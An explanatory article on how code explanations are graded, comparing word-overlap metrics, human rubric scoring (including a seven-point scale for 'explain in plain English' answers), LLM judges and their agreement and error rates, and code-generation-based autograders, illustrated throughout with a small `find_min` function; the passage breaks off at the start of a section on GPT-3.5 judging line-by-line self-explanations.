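# Human rubric scoring and LLM judges for code explanations, and when an automated grade can be trusted

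## What it means to grade an explanation of code

A code explanation describes in ordinary language what a piece of code does, how it does it, or why it exists. It can be a comment above a function, a student's exam answer, or a chatbot's reply to a question about a large program. An explanation of a sentence or two is usually called a code summary, and most research on grading deals with code summaries. In *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) reviewed 29 studies of language models that summarise code, 21 of which worked with single functions.

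Teachers ask students to explain code because the ability to describe what code does on every possible input goes along with the ability to write it. Developers also write explanations for their colleagues. In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) remark that programmers want good documentation from others but are notorious for writing poor documentation themselves, and attribute this to time pressure and language barriers. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce explanations in seconds, so the labour in short supply is now checking explanations rather than writing them.

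The checking matters because people read an explanation in place of the code. If it is wrong, they usually have no second source.

### One function, four explanations

This Python function goes through a list and keeps track of where the smallest element so far is:

```python
def find_min(values):
    best = 0
    for i in range(1, len(values)):
        if values[i] < values[best]:
            best = i
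    return best
```

Given the list 4, 2, 7 it returns 1, because the smallest element is the 2 and Python counts positions from 0. Four people might explain it like this:

| Explanation | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose statement | Returns the index of the smallest element in a list. |
| Line by line | Sets `best` to 0. Goes through the positions from 1 to the end of the list, and whenever the element there is smaller than the element at `best`, sets `best` to that position. Returns `best`. |
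| Wrong | Returns the smallest value in a list. |
| Padded | This helpful function takes a list of values that the caller passes in and, after looking carefully through the elements of that list one after another, returns the index, that is to say the position, of the smallest element that the list contains. |

The wrong explanation is as well written as the purpose statement, and the mistake is easy to make because of the function's name. A programmer who believes the explanation and calls `find_min(prices)` to get the lowest price will get a small whole number instead, with no error message.

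People disagree about which correct explanation of code is best, so a grade means little until someone has specified what it measures. *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in a first-year course of about 1,000 students in Auckland. It used three short C functions, one of which, `LargestValue`, closely resembles the example. Students first wrote explanations. Two weeks later, 954 students rated a mixture of their classmates' explanations and ones by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on five-point scales. They rated GPT-3's as easier to understand (4.12 on average against 3.75) and more accurate (4.0 against 3.78). GPT-3's lowest-rated explanation of `LargestValue` only stated the function's purpose and got 3.7 for accuracy, while its highest-rated one walked through the loop and got 4.5.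 Both were correct, so the students seem to have marked the short one down for what it left out, although the question was about accuracy. Teachers in earlier research had mostly preferred a short, abstract statement of purpose to a line-by-line account.

### Similarity to a reference text

For years researchers usually avoided that question. Around 2016 they began to train neural networks on large collections of code paired with comments, and the test sets contained tens of thousands of functions, too many for people to read. So they borrowed a shortcut from machine translation. They took the original developer's comment as the reference and counted how many words the generated text shared with it.

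The best-known measure of this type is BLEU, from 2002. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. In the form that Haque and colleagues give,

$$\text{BLEU}_n=\frac{\sum_{t}\min\{C_p(t),\,C_r(t)\}}{P(n)}$$

where *t* ranges over the n-grams of the text under test, $C_p(t)$ and $C_r(t)$ are the numbers of times *t* occurs in that text and in the reference, and $P(n)$ is the total number of n-grams in the text. The final score roughly multiplies the results for *n* from 1 to 4, often with a penalty for very short texts.

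Suppose the developer's comment on the example was "Finds the position of the smallest value in a list." The purpose statement shares 7 of its 10 words with that comment, and the wrong explanation shares 6 of its 7. For four-word sequences, the purpose statement matches 0 of 7 and the wrong explanation 3 of 4. The purpose statement scores lower because it uses "index" for "position" and "element" for "value", which mean the same here. The wrong explanation leaves out the one idea that matters, but this barely lowers its score because the formula counts only the words that are present. Haque and colleagues give a single-word example. If the reference has "delete", writing "add" ruins the summary and writing "remove" does no harm, but word overlap penalises both equally.

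Another problem is that the reference usually comes straight from a software repository and may itself be a poor comment, as Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) stress in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. Related measures fix some of these problems. METEOR accepts synonyms and different word endings, ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words the texts share, and newer methods turn each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. All of them still compare one text with another without checking either against the code.

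Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, measured how closely automatic scores follow people's overall ratings of Java summaries. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders put the texts in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. BLEU reached 0.28, ROUGE-L 0.21 and the best embedding 0.43. Asking the language model Claude for a rating gave 0.47, but its lead over the best embedding was not statistically significant. Researchers still use older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE-L because they are free and easy to reproduce. Of the 29 studies that Farjana and colleagues reviewed, 22 report at least one of these older measures.

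### People with a rubric

A rubric is a set of written criteria that describe what earns each score, and a rater is the person who applies it. Following established practice, Haque and colleagues had raters judge separately whether a summary was accurate, whether it lacked important information and whether it contained a lot of unnecessary information. Separate questions distinguish the two faults in the example, where the wrong explanation fails on accuracy and the padded one fails on unnecessary words. A single overall mark could easily be the same for both.

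Describing what each score means helps keep one rater from giving a 3 where another would give a 4. For ease of understanding, Crupi and colleagues gave a 5 only to summaries that need no specialist knowledge of the subject, a 3 to those that developers with experience of the particular system would find easy, and a 1 to those both hard to read and ungrammatical. Other rubrics combine all criteria into a single scale, such as a seven-point scale for short functions.

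Human grading is slow and expensive, though. Haque and colleagues hired thirty professional programmers at US$60 an hour, and each needed about three and a half hours to rate 210 Java methods, which cost roughly a dollar per method per rater. At that pace, one rater would need about 1,500 hours to rate the full test set of over 90,000 methods. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge.

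### A language model as judge

An LLM judge is a language model with instructions to score a text. *From Code to Courtroom* offers a formal definition:

$$E(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{C},\mathcal{X},\mathcal{R})\rightarrow(\mathcal{Y},\mathcal{E},\mathcal{F})$$

The judge *E* receives the type of evaluation $\mathcal{T}$, the criteria $\mathcal{C}$, the text or texts to grade $\mathcal{X}$ and, optionally, a reference $\mathcal{R}$. It returns a result $\mathcal{Y}$ and, if asked, an explanation of the result $\mathcal{E}$ and suggestions for improvement $\mathcal{F}$.

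In practice, the instructions for an LLM judge are a page of text. In their simplest prompt, Crupi and colleagues tell the model that it will see a function and a comment on it, then define three criteria in one line each: content adequacy (how much of the information in the code the comment covers), conciseness, and fluency and understandability. The model has to score each criterion from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) and give a rationale. The prompt ends with the function and the comment. A longer version adds the descriptions of each score that the human raters had.

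For the wrong explanation of `find_min`, a sound judge would return about 1 for content adequacy, with the rationale that the function returns a position and not an element, and high marks for the other two criteria. A judge misled by the function's name might return three 5s and a rationale worded just as confidently. A program then has to extract the scores from the reply, which can fail. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 14 models to check feedback on student programs, and 9.7% of the judgments had no usable label.

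With the prompt above, the judge scores one text (pointwise evaluation). A judge can also compare two texts and choose the better one (pairwise evaluation), which is often easier. It should choose the padded explanation over the wrong one, and it can do so without deciding whether the padded one deserves a 3 or a 4. But one text wins even when both are wrong, so a ranking built from such choices does not show whether anything in it is good enough to use. Jain and colleagues object to popular model rankings for this reason. Pairwise judges also have known biases, including a tendency to change the verdict when the two texts swap places.

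### Agreement and error

The simplest way to compare a person's marks with an LLM judge's is raw agreement, the share of explanations that get the same mark from both. Raw agreement makes a grader look better than it is whenever one mark is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 explanations are correct, a program that passes every explanation without reading it will agree with a careful person on 90 of them.

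Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall pass rates but assigned passes at random. For the program that passes everything, $p_e$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a less extreme, hypothetical example from medicine. Two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, a raw agreement of 0.85. One calls 30% abnormal and the other 45%. Chance agreement is then 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, so kappa is 0.69.

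Krippendorff's alpha extends chance-corrected agreement to several raters and to scales with more than two steps. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, ratings of 5 and 1 lower alpha more than ratings of 5 and 4 because they are further apart. Crupi and colleagues read values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. They rejected an older collection of developers' ratings because its alpha for content adequacy was only about 0.2.

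Alpha can be low because a judge always scores a point too high or because the judge is erratic. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists the coefficient's inability to distinguish these cases as a drawback. Correlation, by contrast, is unaffected when a judge scores every explanation too high or too low by the same amount. Suppose a rater gives the purpose statement 9 out of 10, the line-by-line account 7, the padded one 5 and the wrong one 1, while a judge gives them 10, 9, 8 and 7. The order is identical, so Spearman's correlation is a perfect 1. Pearson's correlation, which measures how nearly the pairs of scores lie on a straight line, is 0.98. Yet if the pass mark is 6, the judge has passed a false explanation. Correlation is therefore suitable for finding out which of two systems writes better summaries, but not for keeping false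 comments out of a code base.

Assessing a grader requires two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong explanations that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that it fails. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false rejection rates were below 4% and their false acceptance rates were above 75%. This failure is easy to miss because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with error rates of exactly 4% and 75% would agree with the human experts on about 91% of all items, but its kappa would be only 0.24.

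Both rates can vary for the same model. Crupi and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo do a related task, judging whether code was correct. It accepted 50% of the Java functions that failed their tests and 35% of the Python ones. It rejected 28% of the Java functions that passed and 54% of the Python ones.

### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

Robinson and Kummerfeld paid between one and two and a half cents per judgment, while Haque and colleagues paid about a dollar for a professional's opinion. Paying more does not guarantee a fixed standard either. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reexamined the three ratings per summary that Crupi and colleagues had collected. Depending on the criterion and the programming language, all three raters gave the same score to only 30–64% of the summaries. Researchers usually combine such scores into one label,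 often the median. This helps to the extent that raters err in different ways. If one rater skims `find_min` and misses the mistake, the other two may catch it.

Language models disagree with each other much less than people do, but their agreement may not mean they are reliable. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations of why programs fail, LLM judges were nearly unanimous on whether an explanation gave the cause and a usable remedy, while the 12 human participants agreed less. On brevity, the people were never unanimous, and the judges' agreement with them dropped. Adding more judges does not help much if they all make the same mistake. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of LLM judges on LLMBar, a test of judges that is not specific to code. The estimated correlation between votes was 0.94 to 0.97 in juries made up of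 a single Qwen3 model, and still 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax models, which were stronger judges. When the judges are near-copies, a majority vote adds little to a single vote. If such a judge accepts "returns the smallest value" for a function that returns that value's position, it will probably do so again on the next run, and it may well make the same mistake on every other function that returns a position.

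## A seven-point scale for human scoring of short functions

Researchers usually check an LLM judge against scores from people, and the check can be no better than those scores. For short functions, much of the detailed work on human scoring comes from programming courses, where teachers set "explain in plain English" questions that ask what a few lines of code do as a whole. Chen, Azad and colleagues (2020), in *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions*, built a scale from 0 to 6 and applied it to 10,024 answers to 52 questions at a large public university in the United States. The function in one question, which returns the index of the smallest element in an array, is nearly the same as `find_min`.

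### The four levels they tried first

The team began with SOLO (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), a general scheme from education research that sorts answers by how well a student connects the parts of a problem. Lister, Simon and colleagues, in *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, applied it to code reading in 2006. Raters of short questions use four of its levels, illustrated here with answers about `find_min`:

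| SOLO level | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Summarises the purpose of the code | Returns the index of the smallest element in a list. |
| Multistructural | Describes all the code line by line | Sets `best` to 0, goes through the positions from 1, and so on. |
| Unistructural | Describes only one part | Checks whether one element is smaller than another. |
| Prestructural | Shows a serious misunderstanding of programming, or has nothing to do with the question | Creates a list called `best`. |

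The levels separate beginners from experts. Lister and colleagues gave 108 students code that checks whether an array is in order. A third of the students stated that purpose and half described the steps without stating it, while seven of eight educators stated the purpose.

SOLO describes how someone thinks about code, so a relational answer can be false. For example, "Returns the smallest value in a list" is wrong if the function returns that value's position. A rater could still place the answer at the top level because it summarises a purpose, or at the bottom because Lister and colleagues illustrate that level with a student who made the same mistake, confusing a position in an array with its contents.

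Clear, Whalley and colleagues had already found in 2008, in *Reliably Classifying Novice Programmer Exam Responses using the SOLO Taxonomy*, that agreement depends on the code. Three raters classified 14 students' answers to three questions, using the SOLO categories and some of their own. They were unanimous on 8 of 13 answers about a loop that adds up an array, 1 of 14 about a nested loop that prints a square of asterisks, and none of 10 about binary search, which finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving it. The researchers then simplified the categories and computed Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the answers identically and 0 when there is no agreement among their rankings. It was 0.96 for the array sum, 0.55 for the nested loop and 0.61 for binary search.

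They give several reasons for the disagreements. There is no clear point at which a line-by-line account with missing details becomes a description of only one part of the code. Raters may disagree about whether a second-language writer's phrase means anything. And because the students knew that a statement of purpose earned more marks, some probably guessed at one, and the raters could not be sure which students had done so.

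Chen and colleagues had similar difficulties at Illinois. They could not place some answers to the index question, such as "place of smallest" and a full sentence claiming that the function prints where the smallest element is. Both sound like summaries of purpose, but the first is vague and the second is wrong, since the function returns the position instead of printing it. With only four levels, agreement also fell when raters chose neighbouring levels. They published no agreement figure for this first attempt, so readers cannot tell how much their longer scale improved on it.

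### Three qualities in one number

The team concluded that answers differed in correctness, level of abstraction and ambiguity, and that SOLO measured only abstraction. They considered scoring each quality separately, but that would have taken longer, and many of the combinations were not worth distinguishing. For example, it hardly matters whether a badly wrong answer is also vague.

So they combined all three into one score. Correct, high-level answers get the most credit, and ambiguous answers lose less credit than wrong ones. When an answer fits more than one level, the rater gives the lowest. They chose seven levels after reviewing answers that raters had scored differently. This is consistent with earlier research, which found that agreement between raters rises as points are added to a scale, up to about seven, and then levels off.

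The authors wrote the top example in the table. The others are students' answers about a function that subtracts `y` from every element of `x`.

| Score | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | All the key ideas, correct and at a high level, with nothing confusing. Correct low-level detail may be added. | "Decreases every value in x by y." |
| 5 | The key ideas at a high level, in faulty English or notation | "Decrease every x in the array by y." (`x` is the whole array.) |
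| 4 | The key ideas, but loose wording or too much low-level detail allows a wrong reading | "Every elements in x[] minus y", with the result stored "in previous position" |
| 3 | Too little information to call the answer right or wrong | "This function decreases scale of vector x by y." |
| 2 | Most of the key ideas at a high level, but at least one thing clearly wrong | "Sets all the elements in the vector x equal to -y." |
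| 1 | Some understanding, but very low-level or with several errors | "Subtracts a vector into another vector." |
| 0 | Almost no understanding of what the code does | "Create a vector named x and each element of x is y-1." |

On the index question, "find out the index of the minimum integer in the array" gets a 6 although it doesn't mention returning anything, because programmers often leave that out. An answer saying the function stores the smallest value in `x` and its index in `y` gets a 4, because both are local variables, which vanish when the function ends, and the answer doesn't mention that the function returns one of them. "Place of smallest" gets a 3, and the answer about printing gets a 2.

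### Scores for the four explanations of `find_min`

By these definitions, the purpose statement gets a 6. It leaves open which index the function returns when the smallest element occurs twice, but teachers of beginners seem not to mind. In *How should we ‘Explain in plain English’?*, Fowler, Chen and Zilles (2021) interviewed eleven members of the introductory programming research community about a Python question on the same task, and none took marks off for that omission.

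The padded explanation also gets a 6. It is correct, states the purpose and contains nothing confusing, and the scale has no penalty for length.

"Returns the smallest value in a list" gets a 2 because it is a high-level summary with one clear error. The line-by-line account gets a 1 because it describes only the individual statements. Adding the purpose statement at the end would raise its score to 6.

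A false summary therefore scores higher than a true line-by-line description. This order makes sense for testing whether a student can see the purpose of code, since anyone who knows the syntax can translate it line by line. It makes much less sense for a programmer who is about to call the function, since only the false summary would lead to a bug.

Teachers do not agree on this ordering either. The teachers Fowler and colleagues interviewed graded a line-by-line answer almost identical to the one here, and the answer "returns the smallest index in list x", which has the right words in the wrong relation. One teacher gave the line-by-line answer full marks and the "smallest index" answer nothing, while another gave the line-by-line answer nothing and the "smallest index" answer 25%. The teachers who graded line-by-line answers most strictly were often those who insisted most on training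 students beforehand to state the purpose.

### Training the raters and settling disagreements

The two researchers who had developed the scale trained five more raters. The new raters read the description of each level with two or three sample answers and asked questions. They then scored a dozen answers that already had scores, chosen for variety, and got feedback. After a second round with new answers, their scores were close enough for them to begin.

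Two raters scored every answer independently. If they agreed, their score was final. Otherwise, a third rater scored the answer without seeing the first two scores, then looked at all three and settled the cases that seemed clear. The three raters discussed the remaining cases until they agreed.

The answers came from two introductory courses, a data structures course, and a paid survey. The questions used ordinary tasks without tricks, and a good answer needed at most twelve words. In three of the four groups, about 70% of the answers scored 6 and about 10% scored 2. In the fourth, an introductory course for engineers, just under 50% scored 6, and the scores 0, 1, and 2 each made up more than 10%.

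### How closely two raters agreed

For each question, the authors computed Krippendorff's alpha between the first two scores, before the third rater stepped in. They used the form of alpha that treats the levels as evenly spaced and weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 6 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 6 against a 5.

The median alpha over the 52 questions was 0.775, slightly below the usual cutoff of 0.8. Alpha was above 0.8 on 22 questions, between 0.667 and 0.8 on 15, and below 0.667 on the other 15. Raters with the same training thus agreed well on some functions and poorly on others. The final scores had gone through reconciliation and were probably more reliable, but measuring their reliability would have required a second team to repeat the whole process, and the study did not do this.

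On one question alpha was negative, meaning the raters agreed less than chance would predict. The code printed the integers in an array, each on its own line. One rater thought the answer had to mention the separate lines and consistently gave a 3 when a student left them out, while the other consistently gave similar answers a 6.

An invented example shows how two consistent raters can agree less than chance would predict. Suppose that 10 of 20 students mention the separate lines and both raters give them a 6. For the other 10, one rater gives a 3 and the other a 6. The average squared disagreement is 10 × 9 / 20 = 4.5. Pairing all 40 scores at random would match some 3s with each other, and the average would be about 3.5. Alpha is then 1 − 4.5/3.5, or about −0.3.

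A sentence of instruction would have prevented this. The raters talked little before each new question, and Chen and colleagues take the rarity of such failures as a sign that the scale works without rules for each question. That seems a little generous given the 15 questions below 0.667. Most of the educators interviewed wanted a general way of grading plus a decision, for each question, about which ideas a complete answer must contain.

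Another question had an unusually low alpha because 97% of its answers had scores of 4, 5 or 6. Raters disagreed about as often and by as much as on other questions, but alpha compares their disagreement with the difference between random pairs of scores. When nearly all scores are close together, that difference is small, so ordinary disagreements lower alpha more.

### What the scores measure

Agreement between two scorers does not show that other people would judge the answers the same way, so the scale was also compared with rankings by six faculty members and nine teaching assistants. Each participant sorted 33 sets of four answers from best to worst without knowing about the scale. When two answers were one point apart, the participants' order matched the scale 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The match was about 80% at two points apart and rose further with larger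 gaps. The instructions told participants to prefer answers that were unambiguous, brief, high-level and completely correct. The result is therefore good evidence that the scale combines these qualities much as teachers do, but weak evidence that teachers would have chosen the same qualities unprompted.

The survey provided a test of internal consistency, which is high when students who do well on one question also do well on the others. The authors used Cronbach's alpha, a different coefficient from Krippendorff's:

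$$\alpha_C=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of questions, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the scores on question *i*, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the students' total scores. For 92 students and 12 questions, the result was 0.954. If the questions have similar variances, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.63 between pairs of questions. The 12 questions seem to measure largely the same thing, but that may include more than code reading, since raters who always marked down clumsy English would also raise the value.

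Among 452 data structures students, scores for explaining code had a correlation of 0.555 with exam scores for writing code and 0.468 with scores on multiple-choice questions. An earlier study by other researchers found almost the same correlation with writing code, 0.559. A correlation of 0.555 means that explanation scores account for about 31% of the variation in code-writing scores, which is plausible for two related but different skills.

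These are good results for a test of students, but they don't include a false acceptance rate, which a documentation grader needs.

### Human scores as a standard

For later work on automated grading, the group reduced the scale to right (5 and 6) and wrong (0 to 4). Fowler, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Autograding “Explain in Plain English” questions using NLP*, report a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 between two members of the research team, which had by then scored thousands of answers. They also compared eight teaching assistants' marks with the researchers' reconciled marks. Four assistants had a 30-minute training session with 20 practice answers and matched the researchers on 83–93% of the answers. The other four had a five-minute introduction without examples and matched on 66–89%. Training probably helped, but three of the four assistants with the longer session had also taught the course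 before, and the groups are too small to separate the effect of training from that of experience.

Ambiguity seems to be the hardest quality to agree on. Chen, West and Zilles (2022), in *Peer-grading “Explain in plain English” questions*, replaced the single number with four categories: correct, wrong or incomplete, ambiguous, and too low-level. Four teaching assistants sorted 160 answers chosen as clear examples, 40 for each category. All four recognised most of the correct answers (34 to 37 of 40). The two assistants who had worked on research into these questions recognised 35 and 32 of the ambiguous answers, while the other two recognised 6 and 4. The first pair had an advantage because they had selected the examples themselves, but a gap that wide suggests that the research group had developed a sense of what counts as ambiguous that the other assistants didn't share.

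A single person's score is therefore an unreliable standard for an LLM judge. If a judge gives a 5 where a rater gave a 6, the rater may be wrong, since experienced teachers often order neighbouring scores the other way. If a judge gives a 6 to an answer that trained raters reconciled to a 2, the judge is more likely to be wrong. On the question about printing integers, a judge could match one rater perfectly and disagree badly with the other, so someone has to decide what a complete answer contains before the judge can be meaningfully compared with either.

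### From students' answers to fluent text

The middle of the scale reflects how students write. Level 5 is for faulty English, and level 4 is for explanations by students who probably understood the code but expressed it badly. Language models seldom write faulty English, so their explanations will probably score mostly 6, with the false ones scoring 2 and few in between. If nearly all of them score 6, alpha can drop even when the raters are just as careful, as it did on the question where 97% of the scores were between 4 and 6.

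Raters also consider the student when they grade an answer. About half of the educators Fowler and colleagues interviewed wanted to grade the understanding behind an answer, and the rest wanted to grade what it communicates. Many forgave phrases that looked like second-language errors, or made allowances for exam nerves. There is no reason to make such allowances for a model's explanation, because its reader can rely only on the words.

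Teachers often give the functions and variables in these questions meaningless names so that students cannot guess the purpose. A correct summary is then fairly good evidence that the student read the code. It is weaker evidence with real code, which contains names like `find_min` that give away most of the purpose.

Fluent text may also make errors harder to notice. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Balse and colleagues in which GPT-3.5-turbo and five teaching assistants explained the bugs in 30 student programs. Half of the model's explanations contained at least one incorrect statement. Teaching assistants who ranked the explanations without knowing their source still gave the model an average rank of 2.48, almost the same as the best human explainer's 2.45. However, they were ranking explanations against each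 other, so they did not have to check every statement, as they would to give a score of 6.

People do catch false statements when the evidence is in front of them. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), participants rated a model's explanations of why a small change in input alters a program's output. They gave low ratings to an explanation that described the year in a date as growing from three digits to four, when both outputs had four-digit years. The explanations for a function that formats byte counts were generally accurate, but several participants found their correctness hard to judge because of unclear wording and too little context.

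## Two automated graders of students' explanations

A research group can score 10,000 answers by hand once, with two trained raters for each answer and a third for disagreements, but a teacher with several hundred students needs marks every week. In 2021 Fowler and colleagues introduced what they believed to be the first automatic grader for "explain in plain English" questions in a large introductory course. The grader was a classifier trained on answers people had already marked, and its accuracy was 87–89%. However, it needed a new set of marked answers for every new question.

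Language models made most of that marking unnecessary. A teacher can have a model write code from the explanation and then test the code, or can ask a model whether the explanation is correct. The second method has better published figures, but the evidence behind them is much weaker.

### Turning the explanation back into code

Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, started from the idea that a good description of a function should be enough for someone else to write the function. Their grader works like this:

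1. The student reads a function and explains it.
2. A program puts a standard instruction in front of the explanation and sends both to a language model, which writes a new function. The model works from the student's words and doesn't see the original code.
3. The program runs the new function on test inputs with known correct outputs.
4. If every output matches, the explanation passes.

For `find_min`, the purpose statement ("Returns the index of the smallest element in a list") would probably lead a model to write something like this:

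```python
def f(values):
    return values.index(min(values))
```

This code looks nothing like the original loop, but it correctly returns 1 for the list 4, 2, 7. Given the wrong explanation ("Returns the smallest value in a list"), a model would write `return min(values)`, which returns 2, so the explanation fails. The model never sees the misleading function name, so the name can't help the explanation pass.

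The result depends on the test inputs. With the list 3, 1, 2, the smallest value is 1 and its position is also 1, so the wrong explanation would pass. But adding more tests can make the purpose statement fail. On an empty list, for example, the original function returns 0, while Python's `min` stops with an error. The statement could also fail on a list with two equal smallest elements if the model wrote a loop that keeps the last one. None of the teachers Fowler and colleagues interviewed took marks off for leaving out ties. Whoever writes the tests is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, what a complete answer must contain.

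### Why line-by-line answers pass

Smith and Zilles tried the method on 6,380 answers to 42 questions from past exams in an introductory Python course. Cohen's kappa between the automated grader and the human graders was 0.57 to 0.58, which is moderate agreement. Two members of the same research group had reached a kappa of 0.83 with each other on similar questions. The automated grader disagreed with the human graders mainly because it passed low-level and line-by-line descriptions that they had marked down.

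The line-by-line account of `find_min` shows why. Its steps are to set `best` to 0, go through the positions from 1 to the end, update `best` whenever the element there is smaller, and return `best`. A model can turn each step into a line of Python and reproduce the original function, which passes every test. Tests can only show that two functions behave alike, and a line-by-line account contains all the information needed for that, often more than a statement of purpose does. The human graders wanted to know whether the student had understood what the lines were for, and this account gets a 1 on the seven-point scale. The difference between the test result and the human grade matters more in an exam than in documentation, where a line-by-line account is at least true.

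Vague answers probably benefit too. Given "place of smallest", a model has to fill in what the student left unclear before the tests run, and it will most likely produce the right function. Raters using the seven-point scale gave that answer only a 3.

Variable names can cause the opposite error. "Subtracts y from every element of x" is clear to a person who can see the code, but a model without the code has to guess what `x` and `y` are and in which order the function receives them. If it guesses wrong, a good answer fails.

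Models have become much better at writing code since 2023, so fewer good answers should now fail because the model makes a programming mistake. This doesn't solve the problem of line-by-line answers, and a model that is better at guessing what people mean may accept vague answers even more often.

### Counting the pieces of an explanation

Two years later, Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) addressed the line-by-line problem separately in *Counting the Trees in the Forest*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the original function and the student's explanation, and had it match each piece of the explanation to the lines of code it describes. A statement of purpose should match the whole function and count as one piece, while a line-by-line account should split into several. The prompt included one worked example of each kind. In the line-by-line example, a student's account of a function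 that sums positive numbers splits into six pieces, covering the inputs, the starting value, the loop, the condition, the addition and the return.

The answers came from a first-year engineering course at a large Australasian university, where 841 students explained eight short functions. Smith and Zilles's method had graded the answers, and students could see the generated code and try again up to 20 times. For each function, two researchers sorted 200 answers by hand into correct line-by-line descriptions, correct statements of purpose, and incorrect answers. They both labelled the answers for two of the functions, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.83, and then divided up the rest.

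The obvious rule, which labels an answer line-by-line if it has more than one piece, agreed with the human labels only 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. Allowing two pieces raised agreement to 81% and kappa to 0.61. The one-piece rule did worse because GPT-4o counted descriptions of the function's inputs, such as "defines a function that takes an array and its size", as separate pieces. The course had told students to describe the inputs because the code-writing model needed them. When the researchers deleted pieces that matched only the line defining the function, the one-piece rule also reached 81% and 0.61.

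These figures are probably a little optimistic for new questions, because the researchers found the problem and chose the fix using the same answers they then scored. The method also still has trouble with some good answers. If a function returns the index of the first zero, or −1 when there is none, a careful student will mention both cases, and the second may count as an extra piece. The researchers suggest adjusting the count for such questions.

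The count also doesn't measure correctness. "Returns the smallest value in a list" is a single piece, so by this measure it is an excellent explanation of `find_min`, whether or not it is correct. Smith and colleagues propose using the tests to grade correctness and the count to grade level, although their agreement figures cover only the count. This division is sensible, but Chen and colleagues rejected a similar one for human raters, partly because it would have taken them longer.

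### Several graders on the same answers

*Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) compares a range of methods on 3,064 student answers to 17 questions. Most of them were 86–88% accurate, so the choice between them depends largely on other things:

- Classifiers trained on embeddings from language models had the highest accuracy. They still need marked answers to learn from.
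- GPT-4 with a few marked examples in the prompt needed very little human effort.
- Pipelines with a separate grader for each quality of an answer could give more detailed feedback.
- Code generation gave students test results to look at, and was slightly more lenient than the others.

Students in an introductory Python course for non-specialists tried these graders and had largely similar opinions of all of them, though they liked code generation the most. This finding deserves some weight because students have been sceptical of and confused by automatic grading of these questions in the past (Orgill, 2026).

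Accuracy changed little. The word-based classifier of 2021 was already 87–89% accurate, though on a different set of answers. In his dissertation, *Strategies and exercises for assessing code writing and reading ability at scale*, Fowler (2024) reports the same 86–88% for most of his methods and finds it comparable to the average teaching assistant's accuracy. Language models mainly saved labour. A teacher can now write a new question and a few examples and have a grader the same day.

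The grader needn't be expensive either. In *You Don't Need a Data Center to Explain in Plain English!*, Jiang and Fowler (2026) tested open models on 620 old answers. The prompt included three correct and three incorrect examples for each question. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were about as accurate as GPT-4o, and smaller models were only slightly less accurate. A university can run models of this size on its own machines and keep its students' answers private.

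The human marks may partly explain the plateau. If experts disagree about whether an answer is ambiguous or wrong, no grader can match all of them. But the difficulty extends beyond programming. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a meta-analysis of short-answer scoring in general, Hardy (2026) calls the task "stubbornly hard" and links the poor results to known weaknesses of language models.

An accuracy of 87% on 3,064 answers means about 400 wrong marks. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether those are mostly good answers that failed or bad ones that passed, which is what anyone trying to keep false explanations from readers most needs to know.

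### GPT-3.5 as a judge of single lines

In a University of Pittsburgh study, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Using LLMs for Automated Assessment of Student Self–Explanations*, Lekshmi-Narayanan, Hassany and Brusilovsky (2026) show that high accuracy can be misleading. They worked with programming lessons in which students study a finished program and explain it line by line. Code generation doesn't suit this task well, since a single line seldom does anything you can test on its own. The older approach is to measure how similar the student's sentence is to an expert's.

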